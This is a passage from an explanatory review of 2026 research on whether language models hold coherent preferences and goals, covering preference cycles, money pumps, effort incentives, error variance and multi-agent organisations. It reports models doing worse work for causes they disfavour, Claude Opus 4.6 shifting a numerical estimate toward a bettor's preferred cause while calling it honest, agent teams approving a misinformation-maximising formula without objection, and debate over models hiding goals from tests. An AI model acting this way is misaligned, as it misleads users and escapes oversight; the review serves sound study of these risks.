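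Mazeika and colleagues' results on delayed rewards look less like consistent maximisation. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fit a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Larger models fit such curves better than smaller ones did. Someone who values a dollar in n months at 1/(1 + 0.5n) of a dollar now would prefer $1,000 today to $1,300 next month, which is worth only $867 to them. But they would prefer $1,300 in thirteen months, worth $173, to $1,000 in twelve, worth $143. If they keep using the same curve, they will change their mind after a year, and they would pay a small fee to switch each time. The researchers compared only immediate sums with delayed ones, so they didn't test whether the models would reverse themselves like this.

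Nobody exploited the models in these experiments, and the results give no evidence that losses had made them consistent. Larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely, which the researchers attribute to overlap in their training data. If the training data also explain the consistency, models are moving towards the coherence argument's conclusion for a different reason from the one Omohundro gave.

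### Making models do the task they choose

A model that only states its preferences loses nothing by answering carelessly. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models picked one of two questions, mostly from Quora, and answered it. In another, they picked one of two professional assignments and began work on it. To save money, the researchers cut off this work after 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words, without warning the models.

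Each model saw 900 pairs of questions, which form 2,400 triples. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between a general index of capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Capability therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation between models (r² = 0.45). Six other measures, including a model's release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences.

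The questions fell into ten categories, such as relationship advice and troubleshooting, and each pair drew on two different categories. This made cycles less likely, because a model with a steady ranking of categories would have few cycles even if it chose haphazardly between two questions about relationships.

A larger difficulty is position bias, a tendency to favour the first or second option regardless of what it is. Wang and colleagues added a term for this to their Bradley–Terry fit and expressed it on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On the professional assignments, the open model Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of 257 to one. An assignment it rated 600 points above another would win 97% of the time without the bias, but only about 11% of the time with the bias if it came second. Since the researchers randomised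 the order, this model's answers were close to random.

Models that reasoned before answering had much less position bias, averaging 101 points on the assignments compared with 417 for models that never did. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest bias, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 on questions. On assignments it fell to −0.25 across 13 models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong 42% of the time. The apparent trend on professional work may therefore come largely from weaker models whose choices depend too much on the order of the options.

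Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because cyclical choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model, since an exploiter can choose the order of the options. The results are less helpful for finding out whether the model has a stable ranking that a better question would reveal.

Wang and colleagues mention a less favourable result in their review of related work. They report that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' stated preferences with the preferences their choices revealed, found only moderate internal coherence. Choices between pairs can't show whether a model cares about the task it picks or would take any other action to get it.

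### Improving one of the options

If a model prefers a repaired road to a new library, it should also prefer a better repaired road to the same library. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of one outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list: the original, three worse versions and three better ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions by changing the quality, not the quantity, of one feature, and people revised some of them. GPT-5.5 then ordered the versions in each ladder, and only ladders it put in exactly the intended order were kept.

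The researchers compared each version with 30 fixed statements taken from the same list, asking ten times in each order. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, one for each version. The monotonicity score is the share of these sequences in which the win rate never falls from one version to the next better one:

| Win rate of versions 1 to 7 | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | Passes |
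| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | Fails, because version 5 does worse than version 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Passes, although improvements have no effect |

Each model produced 3,000 sequences. The scores for the GPT-5.4 family and Opus 4.6 were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
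| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that coherence doesn't rise with scale, though they said their results were not decisive. Three sizes of one model family are limited evidence about scale, especially since developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. The researchers suggest that this may even make the smaller models more consistent.

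Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model, with the largest gain in the smallest. But it lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The score is demanding because a single dip fails the whole sequence. If each of the six steps passed independently, a score of 41.3% would correspond to passing about 86% of steps, since 0.86⁶ is roughly 0.41. The models' choices still tended to follow the improvements. Across all models, 77% of sequences showed a statistically reliable rise, and the closest steadily rising or falling curve explained 93% of the variation on average.

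But the score can also reward a model for ignoring improvements. A model that always answered "A" would score 100%, because the researchers reversed the order of the options in half the trials, which would produce a win rate of exactly 50% at every step. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rates were notably flat. With reasoning, only 58% of its sequences showed a reliable rise, the lowest share of any model, so some of its high score may come from not responding to the improvements.

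### Why few cycles and many reversals can coexist

Ajayi and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that Mazeika and colleagues checked whether preferences over a fixed set of outcomes agree with one another, whereas the ladders check whether they extend to new cases. Some failures on the ladders are nonetheless preference cycles of the ordinary kind. Suppose a model picks a library over a road most of the time, picks the road over a better library most of the time, and prefers the better library when it compares the two libraries directly. Then

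better library ≻ library ≻ road ≻ better library

A search for cycles would find this one only if it tested both libraries and the road together. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, and only 498 of them include any given pair. Even if the two libraries formed a cycle with every other outcome on the list, they would raise the cycle rate by only about 0.002 percentage points. A model can therefore have very few cycles in random triples and still respond badly whenever somebody improves an option slightly.

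A dip in a win rate completes a cycle only if it crosses 50%, reversing the model's preference. If the model chooses the library over the road 90% of the time and the better library over the road 80% of the time, it still prefers both libraries to the road. The monotonicity score counts dips equally whether or not they cross 50%, so it doesn't show how many failures are cycles.

The experiments also cover different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues compared some very weak models with much stronger ones, and a weak model may produce cycles because it can't follow the question. Nearly all the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested recognised the improvements in a direct comparison. Scale may remove the confusion that produces cycles in small models but do little to reduce the finer inconsistencies that remain in capable ones.

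### What the experiments call completeness

Expected utility theory requires preferences to be complete as well as transitive. Some of these studies report that models satisfy completeness, but researchers have used the word "completeness" for properties quite unlike the axiom.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive a model was, meaning how strongly it favoured one outcome over another when asked repeatedly with the outcomes presented in both orders. Larger models were more decisive, which they interpreted as a form of emerging completeness. Decisiveness isn't necessary for completeness, because an agent that is indifferent between two options has still ranked them as equals. It isn't sufficient either, because an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album would look perfectly decisive if it always took the egg when it had to choose.

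In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used "coherence" to mean giving one of the permitted answers. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, and measured the probability that a model's next token was one of the permitted letters. Most models scored above 0.96, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758. Replying "I can't decide" would lower a model's score, although it is one of the few replies that might reveal a preferential gap.

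| Meaning of completeness | What it requires | Can an agent with preferential gaps pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness (Mazeika and colleagues) | Favouring the same option strongly each time | Yes, if it settles gaps by a fixed rule |
| Answering from the menu (Buchanan and Foster) | Replying with a permitted letter | Yes |
| The axiom in decision theory | Ranking every pair, if only as equals | No |

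In Buchanan and Foster's other tests, the models always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were mostly transitive. The lowest transitivity score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku; coin tosses would have scored 0.5. But when the two options were the same investment labelled with different letters, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than both of the others also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original pair. The score for the open model Gemma 4 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold shift in the odds. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference mostly stayed the same despite such changes, so they mattered only when a model was close to indifferent.

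They also showed that a developer can deliberately give a model preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a chosen tolerance for risk, and the model closely matched that function on investments that weren't in its training data. After training, it treated two copies of the same investment almost equally. A developer can apparently make a model more consistent in a narrow area before anyone exploits it.

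A forced choice hides preferential gaps, because an agent must answer even when it has no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of position bias shows how. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was labeled "A". It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o answered "A" to express indifference. Treating such answers as a 50–50 split also made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

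But the same answers also fit a preferential gap. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should choose $3,001 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,001 and at $3,500, that would suggest that it couldn't rank the money against the car over a range of amounts. Jumps of $2,000 and $7,000 are too large for this sweetening test. Averaging the two orders records both indifference and a preferential gap as a tie.

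### Gaps, noise or contradiction

GPT-5.4 without reasoning put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 99.0% of the time, but its monotonicity score was only 41.3%. Ajayi and colleagues take this as proof of internal incoherence. A model seems to contradict itself if it ranks one version above the other but treats the better one as worse when each is compared with an outside statement.

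An agent with preferential gaps could produce the same result. If forced to choose, it might take the egg over the album and then the album over the egg plus a dollar. Its choices would look contradictory, but it would violate only the completeness axiom. As Thornley and Petersen argued, incomplete preferences need not expose an agent to losses. Noise could also produce the result, since a model may have a complete ranking but misread some of the descriptions.

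Ajayi and colleagues reject noise as the explanation because scores varied by subject. Without reasoning, models averaged 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. The comparison is fragile because it rests on only three ladders for personal freedom and four for life and species. Religion, another low-scoring subject, had just one. Noise could also affect subjects differently. A statement about saving a species might beat nearly every alternative in all seven versions, so noise would rarely cause a dip.

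The models' decisiveness is also inconclusive evidence, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. At that setting, asking the same question ten times will usually produce the same answer ten times, even if a slight change of wording would have reversed it. Ajayi and colleagues describe two statistical checks for separating chance dips from reliable ones, but report no results from them.

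A better experiment would start with two options, A and B, where a model's choice between them changes with the order or the wording. Researchers would then improve each option very slightly, giving A+ and B+, and ask the model about them in many different wordings.

| Explanation | A+ against B | A against B+ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Picks A+ | Picks B+ |
| Noise around a ranking | Picks A+ slightly more often than it picked A | Picks B+ slightly more often than it picked B |
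| Preferential gap | Still has no settled choice | Still has no settled choice |
| Contradiction | May reliably pick B over A+ after reliably picking A over B | May make the opposite reversal |

Very noisy choices would be hard to distinguish from a gap, because a small improvement might change the win rate by less than the experiment could detect. A longer series of improvements would help, because noise should let the win rate rise a little at each step, whereas a gap should produce no steady trend over several steps and then a clear preference. The researchers would also have to confirm that the model detected each improvement in a direct comparison, as Ajayi and colleagues did.

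Attaching penalties to choices would provide further evidence. Wang and colleagues report that in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), models played a game for points in which earning the maximum carried a penalty, such as being shut down. Varying such a penalty in small steps could show whether a model changes its choice at one level or has no settled preference over a wide range.

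### What a money-pump trial would add

Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a model's preference cycles to take money from the person it acts for. Their six consistency tests examine a model's choices but don't put it through the trades that would do this, so they don't show whether it would actually lose money. Cycle rates and monotonicity scores don't show this either.

A low cycle rate offers little protection against someone who can ask unlimited questions. If 1% of triples form cycles, an exploiter should find one after about 300 questions, enough to test 100 triples. Many of these cycles may be noise and disappear when the exploiter tries to use them. But a noisy agent can lose money even without a cycle. If it accepts a pointless swap 10% of the time, and each swap costs a cent, it will lose about ten cents for every hundred offers. A trial would have to include the fee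 in each offer, because a model that chooses carelessly between equal options may choose more carefully when one costs money.

Position bias might be even easier to exploit. Suppose GPT-4o, which answered "A" in both orders for $3,000 and a car, would do the same for $2,900 and the car. It starts with $3,000. Someone offers it the car as option A and keeping the money as option B, and it takes the car. Someone then offers it $2,900 as option A and keeping the car as option B, and it takes the money. It has lost $100, as the owner of the egg lost a dollar in the souring pump. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this bias as indifference, but an agent that was indifferent between the car and $3,000 would refuse the second trade.

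GPT-4o might also refuse the second trade if it could see the first. Thornley's policy protects an agent with preferential gaps by having it remember what it has turned down. But Buchanan and Foster ask their models each question in a separate session, which removes that memory. A model working as a purchasing agent could usually see its earlier trades. A useful trial would make the whole series of offers in one session, then repeat the series with the record of past trades removed. If the model lost money only without the record, its inconsistent answers to separate questions would be weak evidence of how easily others could exploit it at work.

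## Tests of whether model behaviour follows a single goal

A language model can give answers that fit a utility function and still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The fourth step of the coherence argument is that systems will pursue goals, so testing it requires evidence of what models do as well as what they choose when asked. In 2026, researchers looked for this evidence in two main ways. Some offered models the outcomes they preferred and checked whether the models worked harder. Others examined models' mistakes, reasoning that a model with the wrong goal should err in the same direction every time.

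### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first gave forced-choice tests to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The options were saving people of various religions or countries, saving various animals, or adopting various policies. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a separate utility function for each model and topic. On average, these functions predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

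The developers presumably never intended some of the rankings. Ackerman writes in *Do LLMs have desires* that the models ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. Such rankings would be alarming if they guided the models' work.

To find out, the researchers entered the models in writing competitions. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had named. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt in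 the same way.

| First version | Second version | Contests won by the first, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at it | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

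Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, while asking for more effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. When the models were asked for more effort, 88% of 59 measured features of the texts, such as length and vocabulary, moved in the direction the judges favoured. Only 53% did so when the models could win a preferred outcome, about what chance would produce.

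The models weren't ordinarily doing their best, because asking them for effort improved their entries. Entries written for a preferred outcome were no better than the ordinary ones, winning 48.6% of the contests between them. A utility maximiser with no reason to save effort might also show no difference between outcomes, but it would be doing its best for all of them. It would try as hard to save one cockroach as to save a thousand people, since saving one cockroach is better than saving none.

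Readers of Ackerman's account wondered whether the models had realised that the competitions were fake. He replied that the models did worse work for harmful causes, such as research into biological weapons, even though those causes appeared in the same kind of prompt. When the researchers let the models reason before writing essays, preferred outcomes still made no difference, and the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning.

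The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison, and leaving out the ties exaggerates any effect. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the upper end of the interval falls from 53.6% to about 51.7%. The experiment therefore suggests that, on average, these preferences have at most a small effect as incentives when these models write short pieces.

Testing whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer is less informative on tasks where they already do their best. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% when no outcome was offered. But Ackerman found that demanding more effort didn't raise scores on those problems either, so no incentive was likely to.

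In the 10% of pairs with the largest differences in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces this to policies, where the models seemed to do worse work for proposals they ranked low. Together with the result for harmful causes, this suggests that a model may try less hard when it objects to an outcome, even if it doesn't try harder for one it favours. That could be a mild form of the refusals that developers train into models, and it needn't involve pursuing a goal.

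Ackerman concludes that seemingly misaligned preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern. That conclusion is too strong, because working harder is only one way a preference could affect a model's behaviour.

### Advice, estimates and persistence

Preferences have a much clearer effect on advice. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five unnamed leading models to rank 72 possible donation recipients and, in separate conversations, to say which of two recipients a user should give money to. The models' recommendations closely followed their own rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they had ranked lower.

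Asking a model whom to give to is close to asking whom it prefers, so this agreement is not very surprising. Slama and colleagues' next experiment was more like Zhou and Ackerman's. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who would donate prize money to a named recipient if the answers were right. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that did better had an accuracy of 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred.

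Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that involved searching the web or breaking into computer systems, but they used only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the experiments provide little evidence about models that plan. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences, or that the preferences may be learned associations with little influence on behaviour. If training does override the preferences, they could resurface where being helpful doesn't clearly require any particular answer.

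In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in newer models. They asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes and added that the user had made a bet. The bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and kept revising until it reached 36 million, just under the threshold of 40 million. While revising, it said its estimate was honest regardless of the user's framing.

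Betley and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of persistence. They told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about sixteen recipients, a correlation as strong as Gemini's would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

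These results don't directly contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. The models were more capable, they rated recipients directly instead of choosing between pairs, and the test measured persistence rather than quality. Any of these differences might explain why preferences mattered in one experiment but not the other. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict play in the last round of several games, when the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would win for itself.

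If a model had a single utility function over outcomes, that function should predict its choices, its advice and how much effort it makes. None of these studies found a function that predicted all three. The fitted utilities describe one kind of behaviour well, but researchers have to test separately whether the same utilities apply to other kinds.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein followed his 2023 survey with measurements of AI models' mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in early 2026, he, Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts:

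error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Count each answer as 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the other three. If the model picks A 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each, then

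bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.22

variance = 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.58

so its error-incoherence is 0.58/0.80, or about 73%. The table compares this model with three others.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 20%, B 80% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| A 60%, B 20%, C 10%, D 10% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 73% |
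| A 99%, B 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

The best model in the table has the highest error-incoherence. If a model is wrong on a fraction e of its attempts at a question, and always picks the same wrong option, the formula gives

error-incoherence = 2e(1 − e) / (2e² + 2e(1 − e)) = 1 − e

The score on any one question therefore goes up as such a model improves, but the score over many questions can still go down. For example, a model that always gets the same 99 of 100 questions right and always gets the other one wrong scores 0.

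Hägele and colleagues based their main results on the probabilities models gave to each option, which requires a logarithmic version of the split. They report that the squared version gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

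### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding was that errors became more variable as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much a model wrote before answering, and variance made up a larger share of the error on the questions where it wrote the most. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt.

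Difficulty could explain much of this, since hard questions take longer and a model that is guessing gives varied answers. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. But the original researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, and found higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar.

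Even so, confusion on a particular attempt may cause a model both to reason for longer and to answer erratically. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors erratic, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence.

The results for scale were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining mistakes became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error, though this trend was noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the critic RobertM notes that Google's Gemma 3 models became less error-incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions, and he considers the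 rising trends for Qwen3 to be noise.

Hägele and colleagues also tested models on an artificial task with a known goal. They wrote a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, and trained models of different sizes to predict its next step from its current position. In the test, each model had to produce a whole path, starting each step from where its last one ended, so mistakes could build up. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

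RobertM objected that the smaller models were biased because they lacked the ability to do the task. Some got stuck partway, which also reduced their variance. David Johnston, who defended parts of the study in the comments, thought the experiment was still some evidence that models learn the right target early. But every step in the training data led towards the true lowest point, so the models had little chance to learn a different goal. The experiment is much stronger evidence about how hard it is to follow a goal steadily than about which goal a model would learn from messier training.

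Averaging several attempts makes errors much less variable. The researchers collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each science question in a set and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the model above that picks A 60% of the time, averaging four attempts would reduce error-incoherence from 73% to 40%, and averaging 32 would reduce it to 8%. A model can't use averaging if it has only one attempt, such as when it deletes a file or sends a payment.

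All the language models in these tests date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer ones. This is a serious gap because the study was meant to predict how extremely capable systems will fail.

### Disputes about the measure

RobertM mainly objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance accounts for at least 99.9% of the error, whether or not the bias figure is already squared. The model is almost perfect, and he asks why its high incoherence score should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to theirs.

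A related problem is that bias measures distance from the examiner's target, which may have nothing to do with the model's own aim. A model that aims to keep a user talking might give a different wrong answer each time because variety serves that aim, and its error would be mostly variance. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has a large bias but no misaligned goal. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors plays each move a third of the time, and an examiner who counted only rock as correct would give that player an error-incoherence of 50%.

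The measure would also miss a model that hides its goal. Such a model would answer test questions as well as it could, and its few mistakes would be ordinary slips. It would look friendly and error-incoherent until it had a chance to act on its goal. RobertM thinks the study assumes that no such model exists.

RobertM also rejects the theoretical argument for expecting incoherence. Hägele and colleagues describe a language model as a dynamical system, one whose current state determines what it does next. They argue that the share of all possible dynamical systems that optimise a fixed goal is zero. RobertM replies, quoting Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic. Developers are deliberately training models to solve hard problems over long periods, rather than picking systems at random.

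One of the researchers accepted some of the criticism, writing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The study hadn't measured how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems.

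The revised versions of *The Hot Mess of AI* and its blog post replace "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The revised post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and adds that the method can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals. But the paper's central prediction has hardly changed.

### Industrial accidents or a misaligned goal

The researchers predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. If mistakes on long tasks are mostly erratic, and future systems take on longer tasks, their worst failures may be accidents of this kind.

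Johnston gave the best defence of this inference. A common worry is that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers tried to give it. It would then competently pursue the wrong goal, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Such a system would keep failing in the same way, so erratic failures are some evidence against the worry, though Johnston thought it fair to call this evidence extremely weak. RobertM answered that he expects both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and that a model could be deceptive whichever falls faster.

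The researchers qualify the prediction by dividing bias into two parts. The first is the model's failure to meet its training objective, and the second is the difference between that objective and what its developers wanted. As models become more capable, the first part should shrink along with the variance, but the second won't. For example, a model trained to keep people on a website will get better at keeping them there, whether or not that is good for them. The researchers believe their tasks had almost no error of the second kind, so we can't infer from their results how often it will occur elsewhere. They conclude that research on badly chosen objectives matters relatively more.

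Error-incoherence on single attempts can also be a poor guide to long-run effects. A casino wins a $1 bet on red 19 times in 37 and loses it 18 times, for an average gain of 2.7 cents. If the target is breaking even, the squared bias of a single bet is about 0.0007 and the variance about 0.9993, so the casino's error-incoherence is 99.9%. But after 10,000 bets the casino can expect to be $270 ahead, give or take about $100, and after a million bets $27,000 ahead, give or take about $1,000. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

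An AI system that acts millions of times could likewise have a large effect in one direction even if almost all the error in each action were random. The giraffe estimates show that a model's values can create such a bias. A single conversation might not reveal the bias, since Betley and colleagues detected it by reversing the terms of the bet and comparing many answers. Erratic behaviour may ruin a secret plan with many steps, but it gives little protection against a goal that a system can reach through many small, independent actions.

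The original blog post said that incoherent AI isn't safe, and developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent accidents. Averaging attempts, checking the work and training models to recover from mistakes would reduce variance. But averaging doesn't reduce bias, so a developer could make a system much more reliable without changing what it consistently gets wrong. Most of the remaining failures would then be systematic, even if accidents had been far more common at first.

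## Experiments with organisations made of AI agents

Developers often have several AI agents divide a task and check one another's work. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as web search or a code editor, and work through many steps without a person. A team of agents is a small institution, with managers, specialists and rules about who may write to whom. Researchers can give the same task to a team and to a single agent running the same model, then compare their results and behaviour, which they couldn't do with a ministry and a single civil servant. This makes these experiments the most direct evidence on whether the lessons of human institutions apply to AI.

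Researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme made this comparison in three studies from 2026. Sohl-Dickstein, who wondered in 2023 whether organisations might be more coherent than individuals, co-authored two of them.

### A consultancy and a software team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built two kinds of organisation and gave them 12 tasks. Ten went to a consultancy, where agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst emailed one another, and a communications director wrote a proposal for a client. These tasks came from cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. The other two went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among coders, who had to approve one another's code. The team had to write one program that decides which intensive-care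 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another that recommends 50 news articles from a collection containing a lot of misinformation.

Language models graded the proposals twice, once as a sceptical client would and once against ethical principles adapted from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. The researchers scored the software by running the finished programs. For these programs, business success meant low costs or many views, and ethics meant few missed sepsis cases or little misinformation. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

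| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In one consultancy task, a bank wants to make 25% more profit from consumer loans, and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poor or from minorities. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. The team proposed to look for customers in postcodes with low household incomes, encourage them to refinance, and prepare documents to defend the plan to regulators. In their blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

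Single agents refused more often than teams, but refusals account for only about 22% of the ethics gap between the two in the consultancy. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also found the teams' work less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72.

The evidence that teams are more effective is weaker. The business grader marked a proposal down for addressing a more ethical problem instead of the client's, and the researchers designed the software tasks so that no program could meet both goals. A team's higher business score may therefore reflect a different balance between the two goals rather than greater capability. The gap also depends on the model. It was similar for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 teams, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

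### How a team loses a constraint

The transcripts suggest two explanations. First, when a manager divides a task, each agent works on its own part, and any requirement the manager leaves out of the instructions tends to be lost. Second, in the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web did not.

Agents also failed to correct one another. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent devised an article-ranking method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved this one without mentioning the conflict.

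In another news run, one agent wrote documentation stating that the system would minimise misinformation, while a different agent wrote the formula for ranking articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The program put the articles with the highest priority first, so 88% of its recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. Its recommendations also attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The formula has no term for views, but the list did well because the researchers had given false articles more views on average. The team therefore came close to its business goal with a program that did not take that goal into account and did not match its own documentation.

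### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams behave differently. They gave the two software tasks to a team of a project manager and eight coders, and to a single agent. They used five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times.

In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. If a program treats t of the 100 test patients, the average cost in dollars is

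(4,000t + 500(100 − t)) / 100 = 500 + 35t

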